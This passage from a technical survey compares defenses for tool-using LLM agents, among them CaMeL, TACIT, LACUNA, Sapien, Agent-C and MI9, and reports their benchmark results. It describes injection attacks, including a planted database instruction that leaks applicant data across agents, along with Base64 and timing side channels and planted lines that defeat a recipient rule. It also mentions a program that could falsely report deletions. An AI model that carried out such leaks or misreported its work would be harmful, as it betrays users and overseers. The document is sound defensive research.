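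CaMeL assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that somebody has written good policies. It also needs tasks that a model can plan before seeing any data, such as "Delete the tickets of test accounts". A model can't plan "do what T-88 asks for" until it has read T-88.

The protection does not extend beyond the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL: an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends notifications. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and hid an instruction in the database to also email it to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their programs, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote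 a program that also emailed the summary to the outside address.

These agents ran without any policies on data, so the experiment tested only control-flow integrity. In the larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with CaMeL running on each agent. The rate fell to zero when agents passed instructions and untrusted data to each other through separate channels. Separating the channels lowered task success somewhat, though less with stronger models.

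The same problem can arise with a single agent. If one program writes an address into a note with `addNote` and a later program reads the note, the host must have stored the label with the text. Otherwise the host will treat the address as ordinary note text.

### Checking each call against the rows behind it

Databases have long recorded which input rows produced an output row. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) uses this idea to enforce rules on queries. A rule specifies the tables the data comes from, the table the query writes to, a condition, and what to do if the condition fails. In one example, a tax agent may add an expense only if it derives from a real receipt with the same number. The software rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule as it computes the answer. This added roughly zero percent to running time across five database engines, while older methods that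 store the full record of sources can slow a query by anywhere from 20 percent to a factor of 10,000.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, extend this to agents by treating each tool call as a row that the agent proposes to insert into a table. The table for `sendEmail` has the columns `to`, `subject` and `body`, and another table holds the results of `getCustomer`. Adapting one of their policies, the helpdesk could write:

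```sql
SINK SendEmailInput E
DIMENSION GetCustomerOutput C
CONSTRAINT NOT contains(E.body, C.address) OR E.to = C.email
ON FAIL RETRY('Send an address only to the customer who lives there')
```

The check blocks any email that contains a customer's address and goes to someone else. The agent then gets the failed condition, the message and the tables to use, and must write its next attempt as a database query that selects the recipient and the text from those tables. Because the host runs the query, it can identify which customer's row the email comes from.

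The first attempt has no such record. The policy above only searches the text, so it would miss the address encoded in Base64. A stricter policy could require the data in every email to come from the recipient's own row, but it would also block the cleanup program's report unless it made an exception for the team lead. Agent-written programs also join and filter data inside the sandbox, so the host can't track those steps. Summers and colleagues say that their work mostly covers individual calls and that future benchmarks should include programs with richer internal data flows.

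They compared their system with nine other defenses on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which attackers plant instructions. With their system, the agent, Qwen3 235B, completed 61 percent of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. Six of the other defenses, including CaMeL, stopped most attacks, but the agent completed few tasks with them. The remaining three left the agent about as capable and nearly as vulnerable as it was with no defense.

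Most of the gain in task success came from the messages. Task success was 36.2 points lower than the undefended agent's when the host ended a run at the first violation, and 10.5 points lower when the host sent a generic warning and let the agent continue. With the specific message, it was 6.5 points higher. Attacks stayed near zero in all three versions.

There are reasons to be cautious about the zero. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the policies for each task, using examples that the researchers had corrected by hand, and a real helpdesk would need good policies for requests nobody has tested. On AgentDyn, attackers also put their instructions in the same document as information the agent needs, so a rule about sources can't separate the two. The policies there use a language model to check whether a text contains instructions to the agent, so part of the protection depends on that model's judgment.

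### Refusing a program before it starts

A compiler can reject a program before the program makes any calls, if the programming language has the right types. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which agents write Scala 3. In Scala, a capability is a value that gives access to something, such as an open file or a network connection. Scala's experimental capture checking records, in each function's type, the capabilities that the function can use. A function that uses none is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't send, write or print anything.

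Private data arrives in a sealed container of type `Classified`. A program can apply a function to the contents through the container's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and puts the result in another sealed container:

```scala
val c: Classified[Customer] = getCustomer("C-81")
val code = c.map(r => r.address.takeRight(8))      // accepted, still sealed
c.map(r => sendEmail(to, "Delivery", r.address))   // rejected
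c.map(r => if r.address.contains("Leeds")
           then sendEmail(to, "Status", "All quiet"))   // rejected
```

The last two functions use the capability to send email, so they aren't pure. The compiler therefore stops the "All quiet" email, which ordinary labels let through. The program can test the address only inside `map` and send email only outside it.

The model and everything it writes are untrusted here. If the model prints a classified value, it gets back "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the user's screen shows the real value. When a task requires a model to read the text, such as summarizing a confidential report, the program can pass the sealed text to a second, trusted model, whose answer is also sealed. To let the program email C-81 about her delivery, the developer would add a binding that accepts a sealed body, opens it on the host's side and checks the recipient.

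The guarantee depends on the compiler, the library and the rules that ban shortcuts such as reflection, which lets code look up functions by name while it runs. The core type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues note that there is not yet a proof for the restricted form of the language that agents write.

The test of TACIT used a software project with a folder of secrets. It paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted attacks, and added 11 requests in which the user asks for the secrets directly or poses as someone entitled to them.

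| Model | Secrets sealed? | Trials without a leak (%) | The 11 malicious requests without a leak (%) | Ordinary tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| | no | 98.5 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | yes | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| | no | 91.6 | 27.3 | 88.3 |

Claude resisted all the planted attacks with or without sealing. Sealing made a difference when the user was the attacker, but that comparison covers only 11 requests. Claude's higher completion rate with sealing may be partly due to the test's limits on turns and time, which it often exceeded without sealing.

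Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with typed programs than with ordinary tool calls. On a coding benchmark, MiniMax M2.5 scored 1.6 points lower. The compiler rejected 0.3 to 7.9 percent of the τ²-bench programs, usually once each. A check takes under a second. The reusable library is about 1,000 lines, and each set of tools needs a few hundred more.

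A developer can also limit what a program may do by choosing which functions it can refer to. This is the idea behind Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, from the same Swiss university, EPFL. The developer writes a program with gaps, and the model fills each gap with code when the run reaches it. The compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there, so it can use only the names in scope at that point. With capture checking on, the scope of the gap is its set of permissions. The helpdesk could write:

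```scala
val total: Int = withTickets { tickets =>
  agent("delete the closed tickets of test accounts and count them") }
withEmail { mail =>
  agent[Unit]("send the total to the team lead") }
```

The code in the first gap can list and delete tickets but can't send email. The code in the second can send email but can't reach a customer record, and only the number in `total` passes between them. The compiler would reject the first gap's code if it returned a function that still had access to tickets, because the permission ends with the block. But `total` could still hold a customer's house number, since that is also an integer.

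The compiler accepts or rejects the code for a gap as a whole. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the program expects a number. An ordinary Python interpreter would subtract the 50 before it reached the mistake. LACUNA rejects the code before the balance changes and sends the model the compiler's error so that it can try again. At the helpdesk, a type error in the last line would prevent all 300 deletions, though a network failure could still stop the program after some of them.

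LACUNA reduced task success more than TACIT did. On 392 tasks from τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0 percent with LACUNA and 90.0 percent with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as on par, but 14 points is a large gap. In the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4 percent of the generated code, and the model had to write about seven replacements per task. For a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 89 percent of the code in one domain. That model solved 29.1 percent of all tasks with LACUNA, compared with 33.2 percent with tool calls.

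### Before the run or during it

CaMeL, TACIT and LACUNA have all been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works in a simulated bank, office, chat service or travel agency while attackers hide instructions in what it reads. For each system, the table gives the percentage of users' tasks completed and the number of attacks that succeeded out of roughly 950.

| Model | System | Bank | Office | Chat | Travel | Successful attacks |
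|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
| | LACUNA | 63.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 63.6 | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |
| | LACUNA | 66.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 1 |

Each group tested its own system, so small differences between their results mean little. All three systems stopped nearly every attack, and task success varied more across the models run with CaMeL than across the three systems. The one successful attack on TACIT was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had planted another hotel's name, and the benchmark counted that mention as a success. Zhao and colleagues explain that LACUNA can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a permission the task needs.

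The designs differ more in when they can act. A compiler checks a program for every possible input before it runs. But C-81's address and C-82's both have the type `Classified`, so the faulty confirmation program would pass the compiler if it used the binding for sealed emails. Only the host can find the mismatch, once it has the actual recipient and record.

A check during the run can do that, but it comes late. The host refuses the faulty program's 41st email, the first with a wrong address, but 40 have already gone out, so whoever restarts the job has to avoid emailing those customers twice. Odersky and colleagues consider the two kinds of check complementary, and suggest putting run-time checks inside the functions that the compiler lets a program call. The helpdesk's binding for sealed emails would be such a function.

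### When labels spread

Labels only accumulate. A value computed from ten sources has all ten labels, and an agent that remembers what it has read has the labels of everything in its memory. Security researchers call this label creep, and it may eventually leave most data labeled too sensitive to send to anyone.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how fast sensitivity spreads when several agents share a task. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among the agents, and made some calls return sensitive data. An agent counted as sensitive once it received such data, even just to pass it on. They measured the share of calls that returned sensitive data or ran after their agent had become sensitive.

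With four sensitive calls and five agents, the share was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when agents that depend on each other talked directly. Adding agents lowered the share, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Even the best layout only slowed label creep. The simulation involved no language model and had no way to remove a label, so some spread was certain from the start.

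Agent-written programs have an advantage over direct tool calls here because the host can label each variable separately. In the cleanup, each customer record keeps its own label and only the total reaches the model, so the model's next program starts without the records' labels. If the model had called the tools directly, its context would carry the labels of all the records.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that estimate how much a value reveals about each source. The total of 300 would then be labeled as revealing almost nothing about any one customer, even if the host also tracked the program's branches. The host would still have to choose how much a value can reveal before refusing to send it.

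### Who may release labeled data?

Useful work often requires sending data to someone the data's label excludes. If the helpdesk changes couriers, the new courier needs addresses that only the old one may read. Removing or relaxing a label is called declassification, and every tracking system needs some way to do it.

The host can apply a fixed rule. In Summers's system, for example, a policy can allow receipts to be released only when each output row combines receipts from at least two users. The cleanup total would easily pass such a rule. But the rule only sets a minimum group size, so a program can get around it by differencing.

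A model can judge cases that no rule covers. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), ordinary code compares the labels on outgoing data with the destination. If it is unknown whether the recipient is trusted, the code calls a separate model to decide whether to release the data. That model receives only the sensitive records and the proposed message, not the conversation, in which someone may have persuaded the agent to send it. Because it has the records, it can look for paraphrases and coded references that a filter on the message alone would miss. It can still make mistakes, and the records might contain instructions aimed at it.

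TACIT leaves the decision to people with clearance. Opening a sealed container requires a permission that the agent doesn't have and can't create. This is the safest of the three designs, but having a person open every container would soon hold up a helpdesk with 12,000 tickets. In every design, the agent's program must not be able to relax labels itself, since an attacker who controlled the program would relax them first.

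### Branches and timing

Labels that track data only through copying and computation miss what a program reveals by which branch it takes. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built. In 40 scenarios where data affected what an agent did next, NeuroTaint detected 37 flows and FIDES detected 17. FIDES also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 control scenarios where no data flowed, against one for NeuroTaint, so it isn't clear that stricter labels would have helped FIDES. The comparison comes from NeuroTaint's developers. NeuroTaint also uses a language model to judge suspected flows, so it doesn't offer the firm guarantee that a simple label rule does.

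TACIT stops programs from leaking sealed data through their choice of branch, because the pure function that tests the data can't send anything. The data can still leak through timing. The function can run for ten seconds if the customer lives in Leeds and finish at once if she doesn't. If the program then sends "All quiet" in either case, the outsider can tell whether she lives in Leeds from when the email arrives. Odersky and colleagues exclude leaks through timing from their guarantee, along with leaks through whether a program finishes.

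The helpdesk could hold every email until a fixed time after the run starts. That removes most of the signal but makes every run as slow as the slowest one allowed. The delay may not be worthwhile for postal addresses, because an ordinary mistake by the model won't produce a timing code. Someone would have to design one and get the agent to run it.

### What the restricted language costs

These systems restrict the code an agent can write. According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter accepts only a part of Python in which programs can't define functions or use recursion. They argue that proving the same properties of unrestricted code in advance would require an analysis in which the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Scala's types avoid this because each function declares what it can use and the compiler checks one function at a time. They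 consider Scala 3, which they help develop, the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities this way. The products from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic run JavaScript or Python, so a helpdesk that wants the compiler's guarantee has to run its own sandbox.

Whether models can write such code well enough depends mostly on how strong they are. TACIT's results suggest that the types can even help, perhaps because a model learns more from a compiler error than from a failed call. LACUNA's results show that the cost rises quickly for a weaker model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen much less Scala than Python in training, which further training could fix. A rejected program does no harm, but the team lead still has to wait for one that compiles.

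CaMeL's restrictions would not affect the cleanup program, which is a loop with one test and defines no functions. The programs that need the missing features, such as the one that matched survey answers to customers, are longer and harder to review. For these, the helpdesk has to choose between a stricter language and a coarser rule based only on the order of the calls that leave the sandbox.

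## How are rules over sequences of calls written and enforced?

A host that can't follow data inside a program can still record the program's calls and refuse one because of the calls before it. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary proposed this in 1998 as history-based access control for mobile code, meaning programs that a computer downloads and runs, such as the small Java programs in early web pages. One such rule lets a program either read local files or open network connections, and whichever it does first blocks the other.

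For the helpdesk, half of that rule is enough, and Schneider's automaton with two states already enforces it by refusing emails after the first `getCustomer` call. To let the cleanup program report to the team lead, the host can apply the rule only to outsiders, meaning anyone who isn't on the company's staff list. Here the automaton handles a short trace, with its states named "clean" and "read":

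| | Call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `listTickets("closed", null)` | clean | allow | clean |
| 2 | `sendEmail("desk@courier.example", "Hours", "Open Monday?")` | clean | allow | clean |
| 3 | `getCustomer("C-81")` | clean | allow | read |
| 4 | `sendEmail("lead@helpdesk.example", "C-81", "Found her record")` | read | allow | read |
| 5 | `sendEmail("desk@courier.example", "Hours", "Open Monday?")` | read | refuse | read |

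Calls 2 and 5 are identical, and the host refuses only the second because a read came before it.

This rule doesn't depend on an email's text, so it blocks an email containing a Base64-encoded address, as well as the "All quiet" email that gets past ordinary labels. But it is too strict for daily work. A program that looks up C-81 can't then email her, or email her address to her courier. To allow those emails and block the others, a rule has to compare the arguments of one call with the results of earlier ones.

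### One policy for each request

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google whose rules make such comparisons. They start from the problem that a fixed rule about sending money must either allow theft or block refunds. Sending money is right when a user asks the agent to refund a payment, but it is theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

Sapien therefore writes a new policy for each request. A language model, the policy generator, receives only the user's request and the tool documentation. It drafts a policy, and a second call to the model reviews the draft against a checklist and produces the final version. This happens before the agent reads any data, so a prompt injection hidden in a ticket can't influence the policy.

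A policy is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of allowed sequences, together with short Python functions. For the cleanup of test accounts, it could look like this:

```python
( listTickets(status="closed")@pages
  + getCustomer@owners
  + deleteTicket(id=PREDICATE(owner_is_test)) )*
. sendEmail(to="lead@helpdesk.example")

def owner_is_test(id):
    for page in pages:
        for t in page.result["tickets"]:
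            if t["id"] == id:
                return any(o.args["id"] == t["customerId"] and o.result["isTest"]
                           for o in owners)
    return False
```

The plus means "or", the star means "any number of times", and the dot means "then". The `@` stores the matching calls, with their arguments and results, under a name that the Python functions can use. So the program may list, look up and delete in any order, but it may delete a ticket only if earlier results show that the ticket's owner is a test account. It may then send one email, which must go to the team lead, and make no calls after that. The host allows a call only if the trace so far, with that call added, is the beginning of a sequence that the policy permits.

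This policy would stop several of the faulty cleanup programs. The one that skips the customer lookup fails at its first deletion, because `owners` is empty. The one with the reversed condition fails at the first ticket of a real customer. The generator can also write rules for limits that appear only in the request. If the team lead asks for the oldest tickets up to T-500, the generator can write a function that rejects any higher ticket number, so the host no longer depends on the program to stop in time.

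Some requests don't contain enough information for a full policy. CaMeL can't plan "do what T-88 asks for" before it has read the ticket. Sapien can permit the read and leave a hole in the policy for the rest. Once the host has the ticket, the generator reads it and fills the hole with rules for the task it describes. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's intent, because the user chose to let the ticket determine the task. It also lets whoever wrote the ticket in effect write part of the policy.

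Code can't check every condition. If the user wants a summary of a document emailed to a colleague, a policy function can ask another model whether the email faithfully summarizes the document. That model receives only the two texts and answers only yes or no. Malicious text in the document might cause it to answer yes wrongly, but the policy would still permit only one email, to that colleague.

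### What "any number of times" bounds

`deleteTicket*` is a valid policy. It means "delete, any number of times", and it permits a program to empty the ticket table. What limits the program is the condition on each deletion:

| Condition on each deletion | Tickets a program could delete |
|---|---|
| none | every ticket, open or closed |
| the ID appeared in an earlier list of closed tickets | all 12,000 closed tickets |
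| an earlier lookup shows that the owner is a test account | the 300 tickets from test accounts |

The second condition stops a program that invents ticket numbers. But a loop lists every page before it finishes, so every closed ticket soon satisfies the condition. How much the rule is narrowed by tying an ID to an earlier read depends on how narrow the read was and how much the rule checks what the read returned. If the lead does want the archive deleted, no condition about owners applies, and the policy reverts to the one in the second row. The language also has no operator for "at most 500". A policy could spell out 500 optional deletions, but limits on quantity are easier to enforce with a separate counter.

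A condition on past results can also rely on outdated information. For example, a policy might permit deleting a ticket if an earlier list contains another copy. Unless the policy also records deletions and ignores deleted tickets in that list, it would let a program delete both copies, as happened with T-7 and its backup.

### When a call fits two parts of a policy

In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and answer a question from Bob. The policy has two subtasks, each a search of the inbox followed by an email, and the agent may interleave them. The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, because the agent might look for the invoice under "Acme" or under "invoice". So a search for "Bob" could belong to either subtask.

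Sapien turns the policy into an automaton and tracks both possibilities. Each is a configuration, made up of a position in the automaton and the results stored on the way there.

| Call | Configurations that remain |
|---|---|
| 1. search for "Bob" | (a) call 1 was the invoice search; (b) call 1 was the search for Bob's question |
| 2. search for "Acme" | (a) invoice from call 1, question from call 2; (b) question from call 1, invoice from call 2 |
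| 3. forward email 9 to accounting | (b) |
| 4. reply to email 7 | (b), with both subtasks finished |

The third call eliminates configuration (a), because only (b) has stored email 9, Acme's invoice, as the result of the invoice search. The host refuses a call when no remaining configuration permits it.

The number of configurations can grow quickly. If ten interleaved subtasks each begin with an unrestricted search, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the searches to the subtasks before later calls rule any out. A policy for a long program should avoid this growth. The cleanup policy does, because each of its four functions appears only once, so all 12,421 calls leave a single configuration.

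### Tests that assume a hijacked agent

Most tests of defenses plant instructions in data and count how often the agent follows them, so the result depends on both the defense's strength and the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that an attacker controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They count an attack as blocked only if the policy permits no sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They also assume that every yes-or-no question to a model gets the answer the attacker wants, and that a hole filled from text the attacker controls permits everything.

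They compared Sapien with an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that a model writes for each request. On AgentDojo they paired users' tasks with attackers' goals to get 949 cases. Toolathlon has longer tasks, over 600 tools and no attackers, so they wrote 212 goals of their own, each using the tools and data that the task itself needs. One goal, for a task that compiles interview feedback, was to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The percentages of attacks blocked were:

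| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon (40 cases), allowlist | Toolathlon (40 cases), Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4 | 93.4 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 93.2 | 35.0 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 94.8 | 22.5 | 85.0 |

On the full set of 212 Toolathlon cases, which was run only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6 percent and the allowlist blocked 32.4 percent. The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon is closer to the helpdesk, where the cleanup needs `deleteTicket` and the danger is using it wrongly.

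An attack counts as blocked if the policy forbids a tool it needs, or if neither a search by Gemini 3.8 Flash nor a manual review found a way to carry it out under the policy. A better attacker might find ways that both missed. But assuming that the agent has been hijacked makes the test severe, and real agents resist many of these attacks on their own.

Most of the successful attacks depended on the meaning of a text, such as the content of a file the agent was supposed to write. These made up 82 percent of successful attacks on AgentDojo and 84 percent on Toolathlon. One AgentDojo goal, getting the agent to say a certain sentence in its final answer, involves no tool call and accounts for 36 percent of the successful attacks there. On Toolathlon, the other 16 percent came from policies that were looser than they needed to be. Often the policy specified the right folder but not the file,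 so an attacker could change other files in that folder.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien than with no policy. The drop was one to five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. On 20 Toolathlon tasks that all four models attempted, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. Many failures came from wrong guesses about data that the generator hadn't seen. In one case the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had written, but the database had "London Luxury".

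The larger overhead is time. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without any policy, and writing the policy alone took 148. On the short AgentDojo tasks, the average rose from a range of 12 to 62 seconds to a range of 66 to 144. Once the policy exists, a check in ordinary code takes less than a millisecond, so checking the cleanup program's 12,421 calls would add about 12 seconds to a ten-minute run, provided the host indexes the stored records so that it doesn't search thousands of them for each deletion. A model takes seconds to answer a question, so asking one before each of the 300 deletions would add many minutes.

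### Checking the calls that a program makes

For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues disabled a tool that runs arbitrary Python, because it would give the agent almost unlimited abilities. They explain that a policy can easily constrain a function such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`, whose arguments show what it will do. If the argument is a whole program, the host would have to analyze the code to know what it will do.

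An agent-written program over typed bindings doesn't have this problem if the host applies the policy to the bindings instead of the code. When `deleteTicket(t.id)` reaches the host, `t.id` is already "T-88", and the host can compare it with the stored results regardless of how the program computed it. Sapien needs only two hooks in the host for this, one before each call and one when the call returns. The agents in the tests made their calls directly, though, so the results don't show how often a policy would obstruct a correct program.

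Programs can also start several calls at once, which causes a problem that rarely arises with direct calls. Sapien checks each call against a stored record but updates the record only when the call returns. As with the simultaneous deletions of T-7 and its backup, a program that starts two emails at once could get both past a policy that permits one. To prevent this, the host has to handle such calls one at a time or record each call as soon as it allows it.

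The other difficulty is recovering from a refusal. Sapien returns the reason to the model, including the code of the condition that failed, and on Toolathlon the agent resolved 84 percent of blocked actions within one retry. A program receives the refusal as an error. If it doesn't catch the error, the run stops partway, and the model can read the reason and write a better program. But a program that wraps each deletion in a `try` block and ignores errors will continue, and may report that it deleted tickets that still exist. Sapien also shows models the policy before they begin, so they can avoid some refusals.

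Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check calls earlier, while the model is still writing them. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language of rules such as Before, After and Seq. One rule for an online shop lets the agent fetch an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. In a test without this rule, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent disclosed the order's details without finding out who she was. A separate model was judging the agent against the shop's written policy, but it didn't prevent the disclosure.

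Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, a solver (a program that searches for a way to make formulas true) checks whether the trace could still end up satisfying every rule if that call were added. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are available, Agent-C rewinds the output and has the model generate another call from that point. Commercial providers don't expose those probabilities, so with their models Agent-C requests a whole new call.

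On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, agents followed the rules in every run with Agent-C. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 77.4 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7 percent. The share of completed tasks also rose with Agent-C, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. This rise is more informative than the perfect compliance with the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them, which is expected because Agent-C blocks every call that the solver rejects.

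An After rule can require a later action, such as a report to the team lead after a deletion. Agent-C allows the deletion because a report could still follow. If the model then stops without reporting, Agent-C can only mark the run as ending in an error. Schneider's theorem implies that it can't make the report happen.

Agent-C steers the model by rewinding its output, which probably wouldn't work for agent-written programs because the argument values don't exist until the program runs. Anthropic's strict setting can't guarantee argument types in these programs for the same reason. The solver could move to the binding boundary, since it needs only the trace and the proposed call. But its formulas include every event in the trace, and the cleanup would produce thousands of events. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service conversations, which are far shorter.

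### What recorded attacks could show

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tried sequence rules on recorded runs without running any agent. They took the logs that come with AgentDojo and with STAC, the collection of 483 chains of harmless-looking calls, and fed them to MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against formulas. Its formulas can refer to data, to the past and to elapsed time. For example,

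delete(t) ∧ ¬◆ approved(t)

describes a violation in which someone deletes ticket t and, at no earlier point (◆), did anyone approve deleting t.

They wrote five general rules of this form, for deletions, disabled protections, payments, data sent outside, and changes to devices or settings. The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the STAC chains and 70.1 percent of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but also 29.3 percent of the runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 percent of the attacks and 79.2 percent of the runs without an attack.

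The cause lies mostly in the logs. AgentDojo gives the agent one message and lets it work alone, so none of its 6,899 runs contains a user's approval. Only six STAC chains contain one. Where a log has no approvals, the rule "no deletion without an earlier approval" flags every deletion, so a list of forbidden words would have produced the same alarms. Neither collection records the time of each call, so rules about elapsed time couldn't run on them. Approvals are more common in τ-bench. In 52.5 percent of its 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show whether rules about approvals would catch them.

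Rules that compare a call's arguments with earlier results raised fewer false alarms. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues flagged a transfer only if its recipient hadn't appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of the 25 ordinary runs, while the share of attacks detected fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The estimate for false alarms is imprecise because there were so few ordinary runs, but the same pattern held across the other models that AgentDojo covers. In 700 ordinary banking runs, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

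They then attacked their own rule by planting one line in the text the agent reads, naming the attacker's account in the same format as a genuine transaction. The rule now accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94 percent of the runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99 percent. They repaired both rules by trusting a value only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines then had no effect, and detection and false alarms did not change. On logs without this attack, the original and repaired rules gave identical results, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the weakness.

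A host that serves typed bindings can easily apply the repair because it ran every lookup and can match each result to its call. The rule must also accept addresses only from a particular field. If it accepts an address from anywhere in an earlier result, an attacker can put their own address in the body of a ticket, and `listTickets` will return it in a genuine response. The email field of a customer record is safer, unless customers can edit it.

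### Who writes the rules?

In Sapien, a model writes the rules and nobody reviews them. This lets the policy fit the request closely, but a vague request gets a loose policy. For a request like "handle my inbox", the generator has to permit almost any action on an inbox. If the lead names the wrong account, the policy permits deleting that account's tickets. The generator also makes mistakes. In one AgentDojo case, it misspelled a parameter's name, which left the real parameter unrestricted.

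The tests used the same model to write the policy and to act as the agent, so a misunderstanding could affect both. If the documentation of `getCustomer` doesn't say whether `isTest` covers accounts that customers opened for a free trial, the model may well make the same guess twice. If the guess is wrong, the program could delete those customers' tickets, and the policy would allow it. The helpdesk could reduce this risk by having a person read the policy, which is shorter than most programs, or by adding a few fixed rules that apply to every request.

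*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules and checks them more thoroughly. It reduces each call and its history to a small set of records, each with a few possible values, such as whether the agent still needs an approval or whether an argument came from untrusted text. GPT-5.5 drafted rules over these records in ten rounds, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and earlier failures. After each round, a solver looked for combinations of records that the rules would permit but a list of security requirements would forbid. Administrators then confirmed the result. The solver can prove that the rules have no such gap, but it can't detect a wrong record, and a language model fills in some of the records.

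The tests measured attacks on agents that could still resist them. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time with the rules for any of four models, compared with 3.6 to 11.1 percent without a defense. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 60.0 percent of ordinary tasks with the rules and 76.7 percent without them, while Qwen3.6-Flash completed 66.7 percent either way.

The rules worked poorly on new kinds of tasks. DeepSeek completed only 10.0 percent of AgentDyn's tasks under rules made for AgentDojo. It completed 22.4 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under AgentDyn's rules, compared with 75.5 percent under AgentDojo's own rules. No attack succeeded in either case, mainly because the rules blocked most actions. A helpdesk that adds a new kind of task would probably have to rewrite its rules.

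*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues at Barclays, 2025) describes a system in which policy staff write short patterns of events, and each agent gets an automaton that tracks them. Patterns usually have fewer than ten events so that people can audit them. In one example, a bank transfer starts a clock, and the system reports a violation if a manager does not approve it within 60 seconds. If the helpdesk used such a rule for deletions and let them through while it waited, the program could delete 1,200 tickets before the alarm. Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81 percent of violations, but language models wrote the 1,033 scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would work on real agents.

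People can also get short rules wrong. Kamath and colleagues point out that combining two Before rules can forbid more than the writer intended. Say the helpdesk wants a program to list tickets, then look up the customer, and only then delete. One rule requires a lookup before each deletion, and another requires listing tickets before each lookup. Together they enforce that order, but the second also stops an agent from looking up C-81's address for a courier unless it lists tickets first.

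### How far back the record goes

A sequence rule also needs a defined starting point for its record. If the host starts a new record for each program, the rule misses an address that one program returns to the model and the model then writes into the next program. The record therefore has to last at least as long as the model's context. Sapien's policies cover a whole task, which is enough if both programs are part of that task. MI9 clears its automata when the agent's session ends.

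Data can outlast the conversation, for example in a ticket note or in a reused container on Anthropic's service. The next conversation's record would then start out clean even though that conversation could still access the old data.

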